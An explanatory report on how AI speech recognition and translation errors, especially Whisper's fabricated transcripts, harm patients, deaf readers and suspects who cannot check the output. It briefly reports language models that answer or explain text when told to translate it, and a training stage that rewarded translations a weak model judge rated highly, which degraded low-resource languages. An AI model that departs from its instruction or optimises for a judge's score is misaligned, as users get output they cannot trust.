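# Harms from AI transcription and translation errors for users who cannot check the output

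## How machines transcribe and translate, and who relies on the result

Speech recognition software turns live or recorded speech into text. Machine translation software turns text or speech in one language into another. The source is what somebody said or wrote, and the output is the transcript or translation. Many users can check the output themselves, as when someone dictating a text message sees that a word is wrong. A patient who reads no English cannot check translated discharge instructions against the original, and a deaf student cannot check automatic captions against the lecture. Such people are dependent users, meaning that they cannot compare the output with the source but must act on it or are judged by it. Which errors reach them depends a good deal on how the software works.

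### From sound to text

OpenAI released the speech recognition system Whisper in 2022, and researchers still build on it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe its design in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. The software cuts the audio into 30-second segments and converts each one into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound carries at each pitch. The software measures 80 pitch bands over 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds, so each segment becomes a grid about 3,000 columns wide. A neural network called the encoder turns this grid into a sequence of numerical codes that represent the sounds in their context. Another network, the decoder, then produces the text one word or part of a word at a time.

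The decoder predicts each piece of text from the encoder's codes and the text it has already produced. In symbols, it estimates P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x), the probability of the next piece of text yₜ given all the earlier pieces and the audio x. Radford and colleagues call it an "audio-conditional language model". A language model is a network that predicts the next word from the words before it, and the decoder does the same with the audio as extra evidence. If a cough covers one word in "take the tablets ___ food", the audio no longer determines the word, and the decoder will tend to supply whatever usually appears there in its training text. That will usually be right, but when it is wrong, the output still looks like an ordinary sentence.

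Transcription systems can learn errors from their training data, as Whisper did during its development. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet, many of which included the speaker's name. Early versions therefore added speaker names that were plausible but almost always wrong, since half a minute of audio rarely reveals who is talking. OpenAI corrected this with a short round of further training on transcripts without names. A tendency to replace a rare drug name with a more common one would be much harder to spot than an invented speaker name.

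Speech recognisers differ in how much they rely on learned patterns of language. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), an overview of the field, explains that modern systems join an encoder to one of several kinds of decoder. A CTC (connectionist temporal classification) decoder assigns a symbol or a blank to each slice of audio without consulting its earlier output, then merges the repeats and drops the blanks. It makes more purely linguistic mistakes, and engineers often add a separate language model to correct them. A transducer has a small built-in network that keeps track of the text so far. Whisper's decoder is large, and *Too Good to Be True* (2026) attributes Whisper's hallucinations (words with no basis in the source) to that decoder's general knowledge of language together with loosely checked training data. The same knowledge also raises accuracy. *Omnilingual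 ASR* (2025) describes a system for more than 1,600 languages, one version of which uses the type of decoder found in large language models because it captures long-range context and makes transcription more robust.

Speech recognition models with smaller decoders can also produce fluent but false text. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined two NVIDIA models, one with a CTC decoder and one with a transducer, the designs that they say dominate commercial use. From a degraded recording about "things about birds that still look like a dinosaur", the transducer produced "things about her that look like a diamond sword". The researchers then switched off the encoder's layers one at a time. Removing a middle layer had little effect, but removing the last one ruined most transcripts. The ruined transcripts were garbled fragments and endless repetitions,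 and none of the 354 outputs that the researchers classified was a fluent invention. Cutting a decoder off from the audio therefore does not by itself make it write a believable false sentence, and the experiment does not show what else has to go wrong.

### Translation models and language models

A dedicated neural translation model has the same two parts, an encoder that represents the source text and a decoder that writes the sentence in the other language. Developers train it only to translate, using texts paired with their translations. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) uses NLLB-200 as its example of a "traditional" system. NLLB-200 comes in versions with 600 million and 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Models of this type work mainly sentence by sentence. According to Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues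 (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, this causes trouble with pronouns, levels of politeness and anything the speaker implies.

A large language model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of general text, and its developers then train it to follow instructions. "Translate this into Somali" is one of thousands of such instructions. The user can supply a whole document as context, or ask for simpler wording.

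Machine translation has "almost fully transitioned" to large language models, according to Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) in *North Small Translate*. Google Translate used a statistical system in 2006, switched to neural networks in 2016 and now uses Google's Gemini models (Yao, 2026, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*).

The evidence that newer systems translate better is less clear than the trend suggests. Kocmi and colleagues, who work for Cohere, compared the company's model with rivals in 2026. When another language model scored the translations, Cohere's model got 83.6, DeepL's NextGen 81.4 and Google Translate 68.2. On a different set of texts, scored with the automatic quality measure xCOMET, DeepL got 81.8, Google Translate 80.8 and Cohere's model 80.6. Part of Cohere's training also rewarded the model for translations that a language-model judge rated highly. That stage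 made translations worse in a few languages with little digital text, whose speakers often have the fewest other ways to get a translation. The judge was weak in those languages, and the team had to add a stage to repair the damage.

Language models, unlike dedicated translation models, can also fail by not following the instruction to translate. R'baiti (2026), in *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, analyzes English translations of Moroccan Arabic expressions by three language models, GPT-4.1, Atlas-Chat-9B and the much smaller jais-family-590m. Some outputs explained the expression instead of translating it, and some replied to it. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) found that Gemini often added background information, such as alternative versions or a pronunciation guide. A bilingual user can ignore the extra material,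 but someone who reads only the output may be unable to tell where the translation ends. If the source was a question to a doctor, they could mistake the software's reply for the doctor's.

### Chained systems

Spoken translation usually relies on what engineers call a cascade, in which one program recognises the speech, another translates the text, and a speech synthesiser reads the result aloud. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026) tested several cascades, including one made of Whisper, Google's Gemma 3 language model and a synthetic voice called CosyVoice3.

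*For the record*, a review of AI documentation in health care (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), describes a study from 2024 or 2025 that ran ten speech recognition systems on narrated orthodontic records. One system turned an instruction to wear a facemask, an orthodontic appliance, for at least 16 hours a day into at least ten minutes. The study covered only transcription, but the same error could pass through a translation chain for a Spanish-speaking family. The translation program would correctly translate "a minimum of ten minutes" as *un mínimo de diez minutos*, and a synthetic voice would read it clearly. Neither program would have made a mistake, since neither had access to the original recording, but the parents would hear an instruction that would defeat the treatment.

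It is often impossible to tell which step caused an error. In early 2026 Feinberg and colleagues read real sentences from doctors' consultations into the voice mode of Google Translate. Professional translators who had not seen the English then translated the spoken output back into English, a check known as back-translation. The instruction "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning". The error could have come from the speech recognition, the translation or the back-translation, and the study's design does not separate them.

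Direct systems use a single model to turn speech in one language into text or speech in another, without an intermediate transcript. They can in principle keep information that a transcript loses, such as tone of voice. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 6 language models that accept speech with 16 other systems, 12 of them chains that transcribe speech and then translate the text. All were built from models of under 32 billion parameters. Chains were the most reliable overall, although the newest speech models matched or beat them in some conditions. The tests covered English, Chinese and a few western European languages.

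For Nigerian languages, by contrast, *NaijaS2ST* (2026) found a consistent advantage for direct systems and linked the weakness of chains to recognition errors that grow worse in translation. That makes sense if recognition is the least reliable step for languages with little training data. However, the direct systems included Gemini 3.1, a leading commercial model, so the systems differed in more than design. Chains remain common because developers can replace one part without rebuilding the rest, as *Timbre-Aware LLM-based Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation Extendable to Multiple Language Pairs* (2026) notes.

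How natural the voice sounds is a poor guide to how good the translation is. In a ten-language benchmark by Koudounas and colleagues, the best and worst designs differed by more than 30% in how natural they sounded but by only a few points in how well they translated.

An AI scribe records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. O'Kane and colleagues describe five steps. A microphone captures the conversation; speech recognition produces a transcript that marks who spoke; a large language model drafts a note from the transcript, sometimes also using the patient's existing record; the clinician reviews and approves the draft; and the approved text enters the health record. Transcription and translation aim to keep everything, but in the drafting step the model has to select what is clinically relevant, rearrange it and leave out the rest. An omission, something in the source that is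 missing from the output, may therefore be correct, or it may be an error, such as leaving out an allergy. Telling the difference takes clinical judgement, and someone reading only the finished note cannot see what was left out.

### The people who depend on the output

The largest group is people who do not speak the language of the institution they are dealing with. The term in US law is limited English proficiency, which the California Health Care Foundation (CHCF, 2026) applies to people whose primary language is not English and who have limited ability to read, write or understand it. Patients need to know what a doctor told them to do. Defendants need to follow the case against them, and a translation of their own words may become evidence in it. Asylum seekers have an additional difficulty because officials may judge their credibility by comparing details across several translated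 accounts.

Deaf and hard-of-hearing people who read automatic captions may know the language perfectly but be unable to hear the speech being transcribed. People whose words others record, such as a patient in a visit with an AI scribe or a suspect in a police interview, know what they said but may never see the resulting text. Some may not know that software is producing it. O'Kane and colleagues cite a survey of general practitioners in which 59% routinely asked for the patient's consent.

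Yao wrote in April 2026 that more than a billion people a month use Google to translate about a trillion words. Those totals include menus and song lyrics as well as consent forms, so they are a poor measure of high-stakes use.

*Healthcare providers' use and acceptance of translation technologies in multilingual healthcare settings* (Kreienbrinck, Hanft-Robert and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 443 health and social care providers in Germany and Romania, conducted between September and December 2025. In the three months before the survey, 65.0% had used translation technology, often without training or guidelines from their employer. The researchers recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts, and only among providers who regularly met patients with limited command of the local language, so the share among all clinicians is probably lower.

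A shortage of interpreters explains much of this use. JUCM's *Many Physicians Lack Reliable Resources For Language Interpretation* summarises a survey of 230 primary care physicians, in which 50.4% regularly used professional interpreters and 53.0% regularly relied on relatives or untrained staff. *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* reports interviews with 20 caregivers and 22 clinicians in children's medicine. Both groups used Google Translate when no professional service was available, and caregivers used it for instructions after a visit and messages from the clinic. Studies of migrant patients also mention Google Translate more than any other AI tool, according to *The patient-safety implications of AI-based communication with migrants in general practice*. Clinicians in those studies described their uses as lower-stakes, but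 the examples include taking a patient's history, when doctors learn about allergies and current medicines.

O'Kane and colleagues can say only that dentists may be adopting AI scribes faster than the tools are being evaluated. Only three of the 57 studies in their review came from a dental setting. The surveys of translation tools cover only clinical settings, so they leave out the police officers, courts and asylum offices that use the same apps, as well as the deaf people who rely on automatic captions.

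## What it means to be unable to check an output

To check an output against its source, a person needs access to both, enough knowledge of each language to understand them, and time. People who cannot check may lack any of these. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025), a paper on ordinary users of machine translation, distinguishes two common situations: people who translate to read don't know the source language, and people who translate to communicate don't know the language of the output. People who rely on captions, read case files or work in busy clinics may instead lack access to the source or time to check.

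| Person | What they have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf student reading captions | The captions | The speech |
| Patient reading translated discharge instructions | The translation | The language of the original |
| Clinician handing over those instructions | The original | The language of the translation |
| Person described in someone else's translated statement | Often neither text | The source and the output |
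| Bilingual clinician in a crowded clinic | Both texts and both languages | Time |

A method that helps one user who cannot check an output may be useless to another. Back-translation gives an English-speaking clinician a second English text to compare with the first, but it doesn't help a patient who reads no English.

### People who can check a little

A clinician who knows some Spanish seems to fall outside the table. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested people in roughly this position, though with less at stake. They asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. Visitors saw a Spanish message beside an English translation and chose which of two photographs showed the place she described. The researchers translated the messages with Llama-3 8B, ChatGPT and GPT-4,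 sometimes altering the Spanish first to provoke errors. In one example, *Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas* ("I stepped on letters and signs in many languages") became "Write letters and signs of many languages", and the wrong photograph showed sticky notes with writing on them.

The 36 visitors with strong Spanish noticed every type of error. The 353 with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed changes of meaning, and misleading translations made them choose the wrong photograph more often. The example suggests why they missed these changes. Someone with a little Spanish can match *letras* with "letters" and *muchos* with "many" but still miss the verb, which shows where she was standing. So it is more useful to ask whether a person can detect a particular error than whether they can check output in general. A clinician might spot the wrong body part in a Spanish instruction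 but not notice that "unless" had been left out.

Practice may help users judge which translations are unreliable. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people French recordings with English translations by Whisper. Participants decided which sentences to send to a professional translator before a program answered a question about the passage. They earned points for a correct answer, with a deduction for each sentence sent, and lost six points if they overlooked the sentence that mattered. Over 16 passages, people with intermediate French improved the most. The 13 with only basic French struggled to learn where the system failed and tended to send more sentences as a precaution. Even those who improved relied mainly on surface signs, such as a sentence that looked incomplete. Participants also got feedback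 on every passage by winning or losing points, whereas a clinician who hands over a faulty translation may never hear about it.

Some knowledge of a language can also make people overconfident. *Teaching Medical Spanish to Improve Population Health* reports that after some short courses, resident doctors used interpreters less but still made errors in Spanish. *Experiences of NICU healthcare workers serving a high-risk population* reports that in a Texas neonatal intensive care unit, 7 of 15 staff who were not Spanish speakers knew some Spanish, and several used it to try to verify their colleagues' interpreting. Such a check can help by prompting a question, but it is worse than no check if people take silence to mean that the interpreting was right.

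A hard-of-hearing person who catches part of the speech has a similar problem, because they can check the captions only against the words they heard, and they need the captions for the words they missed. Their hearing and the captions also tend to fail together. *Empowering the Deaf and Hard of Hearing Community* (2024) lists background noise and fast speech among the causes of caption errors, and both also make listening harder. It adds that even small inaccuracies can significantly impair comprehension for people who rely on captions alone.

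Conversation offers a check that a document does not, because the other person's reply can reveal an error. If a doctor asks "Where does it hurt?" and the patient answers "On Tuesday", both know that something has gone wrong. But if the software turns "Do you take it with food?" into "Do you take food?" and the patient says yes, the error goes unnoticed because the answer fits both questions.

Not all errors come to light during a translated conversation. *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (2025) covers 14 two-person meetings held across languages with automatic translation, in which two annotators marked 222 misunderstandings. They attributed 36.5% to translation errors and the rest to delays, technical faults and ordinary human misunderstanding. The participants acknowledged only 57% of all the misunderstandings. That figure covers every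 cause, so the share for translation errors alone could be higher or lower.

People may notice that they can no longer check an output. *Designing Transparent AI-Mediated Language Support for Intergenerational Family Communication* (2026) tested GenSync, a tool that interprets messages between relatives of different generations. Participants rated the quality of their conversation at 3.00 out of 5 without the tool, 2.62 when they saw only its interpretation, and 3.53 when they saw the interpretation beside the original. Several said they gave the interpretation alone a low score because they could not verify what the other person had said. These participants could evidently manage some conversation without the tool, so they could understand some of the original. Seeing the original would help much less for somebody who knew none of the language.

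### Fluency and plausibility

Someone who cannot compare an output with its source can still reasonably ask whether it reads well and whether it makes sense in the circumstances. In older evaluations of machine translation, human judges' scores for fluency and for accuracy of meaning were correlated, so clumsy text was a fair warning that the translation might be wrong. But once nearly all output reads well, including output with errors, fluency is weak evidence that a given sentence is correct.

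*Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) reports an early experiment on how people respond to translation errors. It showed 89 people in the United States five news translations, taken from systems in a 2016 research competition but presented as the work of one system. After rating their trust, participants saw a human translation of the same passage and could revise their ratings. Only the fourth translation differed between groups: one group got a good translation, another a clumsy one, and the third a fluent one with the wrong meaning.

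The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, but trust recovered as soon as a good translation followed. The fluent but wrong translation lowered trust in the system by 0.21, which was statistically indistinguishable from the change in the group that saw only good translations. Trust in the wrong translation itself rose from 3.00 to 3.11 after participants saw the human version, a difference well within what chance could produce.

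This was a pilot with one example of each error and nothing at stake for participants. Martindale and Carpuat also did not test whether participants understood the human translation, so some may not have noticed that the two texts disagreed. Fluent but misleading translations were rare at the time, making up about 1% of the competition's output. Still, *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025), which draws together later research, also concludes that errors of fluency tend to lower trust more than errors of meaning.

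In the museum experiment, Xiao and colleagues told visitors after each choice whether they had picked the right photograph. At the end, visitors rated their willingness to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 3.00 among those who had seen harmless errors of meaning, 2.90 among those whose errors pointed to the wrong photograph, and 2.81 among those who had seen clumsy English. The differences are small, but they suggest that people do rate a system lower for fluent errors once those errors have had consequences for them, though users who depend on a system often never learn what those consequences were.

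At the museum, the 63 visitors who knew no Spanish did not reliably notice even clumsy English in the translations, which they could have judged without looking at the Spanish. The group was small, so the analysis could have missed a real but modest effect. Xiao and colleagues concluded that people who did not know the source language often relied on a translation because they had no way to judge it, not because they were confident it was right.

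Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 72 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to give to a neighbour. The researchers used human translations from an earlier dataset, in which errors had been planted, and bilingual annotators judged which were safe. Without any help, participants were right about 73.3% of the safe translations and 50.9% of the unsafe ones, which is about chance. They would have passed on roughly half of the translations that needed a bilingual reviewer.

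Participants approved good translations more often than bad ones, so they were not guessing blindly. Spanish shares many words with English, and an English reader can notice a missing number or name. Someone checking Somali or Chinese would probably have fewer of these clues. Some kinds of added information about translation quality raised the scores.

In *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) studied whether senders' views of a translation change when they learn how well it worked. English speakers recorded a request of 40 to 60 words, such as a question for a pharmacist, and one of four systems translated it into Portuguese. Three were direct speech translation models (Phi-4 Multimodal, Voxtral Small and DeSTA2), and the other chained Whisper large-v3 to the translation model Tower+ 9B. The senders, who knew no Portuguese, rated their satisfaction with the translation, their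 trust in it and their willingness to rely on it. They then rated it again after seeing how well a Portuguese reader had answered questions about it and how a bilingual judge had scored it.

Across 1,738 judgments, average ratings fell in every group. Among white American speakers they fell from 4.06 to 3.87 out of 5, among Black American speakers from 3.68 to 3.48, and among native Hindi speakers from 3.76 to 3.35. The ratings also became more spread out, as one would expect if senders had been giving good and bad translations similar ratings and could now tell them apart. Attanasio and colleagues think the Hindi speakers' larger drop probably reflects poorer translations. If so, the people who got the worst translations had little sign of it beforehand, since their first ratings were slightly higher than those of the Black American speakers.

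Readers may be unable to check an output even when both texts are in their own language. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people an English text beside a version presented as its translation into Chinese and back. The version was actually a ChatGPT-4 paraphrase made for easy reading, and for some participants a researcher had restored content that the paraphrase dropped. With simple stories, people rated the fuller version higher, at 5.85 against 5.27 on a seven-point scale. With passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, they rated the two versions almost identically, at 5.23 and 5.21, although the easy version shared far fewer content words with the original.

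Mao and colleagues call this an evaluability gap: people can see the source and still fail to judge what the output has kept. The experiment used only two texts of each kind and collected the ratings for the two versions at different times between August 2023 and February 2025, so something other than difficulty could be the cause. Still, a consent form or a court notice is closer to Marcus Aurelius than to a children's story, so showing users the original may not help much with the documents that matter most.

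### A greeting that led to an arrest

In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. Magid (2017) reports in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* that a police spokeswoman confirmed the man was arrested on suspicion of incitement and released soon afterwards, when the suspicion proved false. Most of the other details come from the newspaper *Haaretz*. Police would neither confirm nor deny its account, according to *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (Arab News, 2017).

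A Palestinian man posted a photograph of himself on Facebook, smiling beside a bulldozer with a coffee and a cigarette, and wrote "good morning" in colloquial Arabic. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’* reports that Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The greeting differs by one letter from the Arabic for "hurt them". No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before police arrested him.

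The mistranslation was two words of correct Hebrew, so nothing in the wording alerted the officers to an error. The photograph made it plausible because it showed a bulldozer, and attackers had used bulldozers before. A reader with no suspicions might have given more weight to the coffee in the picture. Plausibility depends on what the reader already expects, so it is an especially poor safeguard in police work.

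The officers could not read the Arabic the worker had written. He knew what it meant, but this did not help him until police questioned him and the translation mistake was discovered. An Arabic-speaking officer could have found it before the interrogation.

### The comparison with human interpreters

People cannot check a human interpreter either. A patient who speaks only Vietnamese cannot compare the doctor's words with an interpreter's version or an app's, and hospitals have long asked patients to accept this with interpreters. On this view, being unable to check is an old and tolerable condition, and it is unclear why software should cause special concern.

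The usual reply is that people trust interpreters for other reasons, because interpreters are trained, have a professional duty, can ask what somebody meant, and are accountable for mistakes. Some of these reasons are stronger than others.

Interpreters' training seems to matter. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* describes a 2012 study of Spanish-language visits to a children's emergency department, in which 12% of professional interpreters' errors were clinically significant, compared with 22% of untrained interpreters' errors. A hospital can verify an interpreter's training even when the patient cannot check what the interpreter says. But a developer can also test software, and on far more sentences than any interpreter's examination contains, so being able to verify competence is not by itself a reason to prefer human interpreters.

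A better argument for human interpreters is that they can ask questions. An interpreter who does not catch a dose can ask the doctor to repeat it, while a speech recogniser will usually fill the gap with a likely word. Trained interpreters also clarify medical information and mediate cultural differences, according to research cited in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, finds that current systems often miss idioms and emotional tone, which can prompt a person to ask. Developers could build software that asks "Did you say fifteen or fifty?", but it would first have to detect when its output is uncertain. The argument is also weaker for documents, since the translator of a leaflet is rarely present when the patient reads it.

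Interpreters have a duty to the people they interpret for and can be held accountable, so they have reasons to be careful and to admit mistakes. They can also explain later what they heard and why they chose a word. Software has no duty, though the hospital that chose it does. Nobody can be sanctioned for an error until somebody discovers it, and a human interpreter's error is also hard to discover when the interpretation sounds fluent.

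These arguments support relying on trained interpreters, but many people do not get one. In the Texas unit, only 3 of the 17 staff who spoke Spanish were certified medical interpreters, and nobody interviewed reported using the virtual interpreting service. Nurses took over one another's tasks so that a Spanish-speaking colleague could interpret. In the interviews for *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, caregivers imagined using AI on evenings and weekends, when they thought interpreters were harder to get. A parent at two in the morning may be choosing between an app and a nurse with school Spanish, and the reasons for trusting trained interpreters do not establish which is better.

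## Fabricated content and how it differs from ordinary error

Speech recognition and machine translation make ordinary errors, but they also sometimes fabricate content, which researchers call hallucination. For someone who sees only the output, the first question is whether anything looks wrong. Suppose a nurse says, "Don't take the white tablets with milk. Call us if you get a rash."

| Error | Possible output | What the patient would notice |
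|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | "Don't take the white tablets with silk. Call us if you get a rash." | A word that makes no sense |
| Omission | "Don't take the white tablets with milk." | Nothing |
| Reversed meaning | "Take the white tablets with milk. Call us if you get a rash." | Nothing, unless they know the drug |
| Fabrication | "Don't take the white tablets with milk. Call us if you get a rash. The nurse will visit on Monday." | Nothing until Monday |

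These categories overlap. The reversed instruction comes from losing one word, so it is also an omission. A bad enough mishearing can also produce a sentence unlike anything the speaker meant. One of the NVIDIA recognisers that Sayed and colleagues tested in 2026 was given a sentence saying that a tiger's roar "is not like the full voiced roar of a lion" and produced "the general war is not the 1st word of alien". Several of the wrong words sound like the right ones, yet the researchers' language-model judge classed the output as a fabrication. For translation, the 2023 dataset *HalOmi* defines a hallucination as containing information completely unrelated to the source, and an omission as leaving out some of the source's information.

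Readers can often spot a misheard word and correct it. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, give the example of "orchestra violence", which most people would correct to "orchestra violins" because "violence" is out of place but sounds like the right word. An invented sentence has no spoken words behind it to recover, and it doesn't clash with the text around it. The software produced it because it was a likely continuation of the preceding words, so a reader who checks whether it fits the context is using much the same criterion that produced it.

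Fabrications are not always harder to notice than ordinary errors. A transcript looks normal when "fifty" is misheard as "fifteen", while some fabrications are absurd, such as the web address SnowBibbleDog.com that Whisper added to a remark about a Cinderella picture book.

### Whisper in 2023

Koenecke and colleagues carried out the first large outside evaluation of Whisper's transcripts. They used AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group who do not. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The 437 participants talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of recordings into 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long and lasting 10 seconds on average. Speakers with aphasia accounted for 5,335 segments and the control group for 7,805.

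The researchers sent every segment through OpenAI's online Whisper service twice, once in April 2023 and once in May. This method relied on Whisper's tendency to invent something different each time. A program picked out the segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than a human transcript of the same audio, and the researchers checked these by hand. In one segment, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April, Whisper got most of this right and then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." In May, it added an instruction to take two or three sticks and dip them in egg wash.

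The check confirmed fabricated text in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total. Whisper had transcribed each segment twice, and 312 of the 26,280 transcripts (1.2%) contained fabrications, so 125 segments had fabrications in both transcripts and 62 in only one. The Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2024) reported 187 hallucinations in more than 13,000 snippets, but 187 is the number of affected segments, and the number of transcripts with fabrications is 312.

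Both percentages apply to very short clips, so they understate the risk for a whole conversation. If every ten seconds of audio had an independent 1.4% chance of a fabrication, a ten-minute recording would probably contain at least one, and an hour-long recording almost certainly would. This estimate is rough because real errors probably cluster in noisy or halting recordings. Still, it makes it less surprising that, as Fortune also reported, a University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings found fabrications in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected.

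The count of 187 is probably too low because the program could not detect fabrications that were identical in both runs. The researchers also did not count text in other languages, which Whisper sometimes produced even when they had set the language to English. One output in Chinese repeated a phrase and ended with the words for "thanks for watching".

Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the 312 transcripts as harmful in at least one of three ways. In 19%, the invented text contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. After one speaker described a boy with an umbrella, Whisper added that he "killed a number of people". In 13%, the invented text included false names, relationships or health conditions, and in 8% it imitated a video presenter, thanked an audience or gave a website. The researchers judged harm from the wording alone. The recordings were research interviews and nobody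 acted on the transcripts, so the 38% counts those with text that could cause harm in a police file or a medical record. The study did not measure actual harm to anyone.

Whisper fabricated text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. A similar gap remained when the researchers matched speakers by age, gender, race and education. They suspected that pauses contributed to the gap, since on average 41% of the length of the aphasia recordings contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the control group. Within each group, though, segments with fabricated text contained only slightly more silence than the rest (42.4% against 40.6% for aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for controls). In a statistical model that included several factors, fabrication was associated with both a larger share of silence and a larger number of words. Silence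 seems to raise the risk of fabrication, but it is a poor predictor of which segments will contain it.

In December 2023 the researchers ran the 187 segments again, and 12 still produced fabrications, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Chance cannot explain most of the drop, since two-thirds of the segments had failed in both earlier runs, though some drop was expected because the researchers had chosen segments that had failed before. Koenecke and colleagues credit updates that OpenAI made in late November. They also reran a random sample of 250 segments from the full set and found one new fabrication, about going to see somebody called Dorothy Maxwell. That sample is too small to establish the new rate, since even at the old rate it would have contained only three or four affected segments.

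Rival systems produced no comparable fabrications on the same 187 segments. The researchers tested Google's system in April and December 2023, and those of Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI in January 2024. They concluded that fabrication was at that time a problem specific to OpenAI. The comparison favours the rivals, because it used only segments on which Whisper had already failed and so excluded any that caused trouble only for a rival system.

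Recognisers other than Whisper also fabricate content. Sayed and colleagues ran two NVIDIA models on 10,058 recordings, most of which had noise, echo or other damage. In the outputs they checked, they confirmed one fluent fabrication by one model and ten by the other. Judging from their sample, a complete check of the second model would have found about 36, or 0.4%. They counted an output only if, taken as a whole, it was substantially off the subject. Most of the Whisper examples would not have been counted, because the invented words followed an accurate transcription, so this 0.4% is not comparable with the 1.4% for Whisper.

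### Why speech recognisers invent text

Audio without speech is the most reliable trigger for fabrication. The correct transcript of a recording of a barking dog is blank, so any text is fabricated. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper large-v3, a version from late 2023, on recordings without speech. It produced text for 40.3% of them.

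The rate varies widely with the type of sound. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports that the same version produced text for 44% of clips in a collection of environmental sounds and 76% in a collection of city noise. The much smaller Whisper small produced text for only 12% of the city recordings, so a larger model is not necessarily safer.

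To catch text invented when nobody is speaking, Whisper uses its decoder, the network that writes the text, to also estimate the probability that there is no speech. If the estimate is above 0.6, the software discards the text. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala point out that the same network therefore writes the transcript and supplies the evidence for rejecting it. A separate speech detector would at least make its mistakes independently of the decoder.

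The second proposed cause is that the decoder builds on its own words. When the audio contains nothing useful, the decoder does little more than predict text from what it has already written. Each invented word then becomes context for the next. This would explain why fabrications are so coherent. It would also explain loops, as when Whisper followed a description of Cinderella's clothes with "And she's wearing a pretty dress. And she's wearing a pretty".

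The reason the inventions changed from one run to the next is less obvious, because Koenecke and colleagues had left the setting that controls randomness at zero. They suggest that Whisper relies too heavily on language modelling. OpenAI's 2022 description of Whisper offers a more specific explanation. When the first attempt at a passage looks improbable or too repetitive, the software tries again with more randomness. Silence and noise are likely to trigger these retries, so transcripts of the hardest audio may be the least predictable.

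Many of the phrases probably come from training data. Barański and colleagues collected outputs that Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala summarise as repeated acknowledgements, subtitle-style phrases, fillers, applause markers and imitations of animal sounds. Such text often appears in video subtitles while music plays or nobody talks. A model trained on recordings paired with subtitles could therefore learn to associate music at the end of a clip with "thanks for watching".

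The evidence for this is circumstantial. Koenecke and colleagues cite a newspaper report that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos as training material for GPT-4. That report concerns the use of Whisper's output to train another model, so it is not direct evidence of what Whisper was trained on. The recurring phrases are better evidence, because people rarely thank an audience for watching except in videos.

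Sayed and colleagues describe a more general condition, grounding failure, in which the audio no longer adequately constrains the text. Silence, echo or a distorted telephone line can cause it. They argue that a fluent fabrication requires grounding failure, but that grounding failure can also produce a blank, or the loops and fragments they got by switching off the encoder's last layer. The decoder's tendency to continue text may be what turns a loss of grounding into a believable sentence.

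### What the fixes achieve

The simplest remedy is to remove silence from the recording. Koenecke told Healthcare Brew (2024) that users could do this by adjusting a loudness threshold, since silence at the start and end of a file seemed to trigger fabrications. A separate speech detector can also remove noise and music before the audio reaches Whisper, but Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala note that the transcript then depends on a second piece of software. Barański and colleagues compiled a "bag of hallucinations", a list of frequently fabricated phrases that a program can delete from finished transcripts. This method misses fabrications that aren't on the list and could delete words that were actually spoken, such as a patient's "thank you".

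*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes patterns in the activity of Whisper's encoder that distinguish audio likely to produce fabrications. Altering those patterns as the software ran reduced the share of recordings without speech that produced fabricated text from 86.88% to 27.33% for Whisper large-v3 and from 72.63% to 14.11% for Whisper small, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

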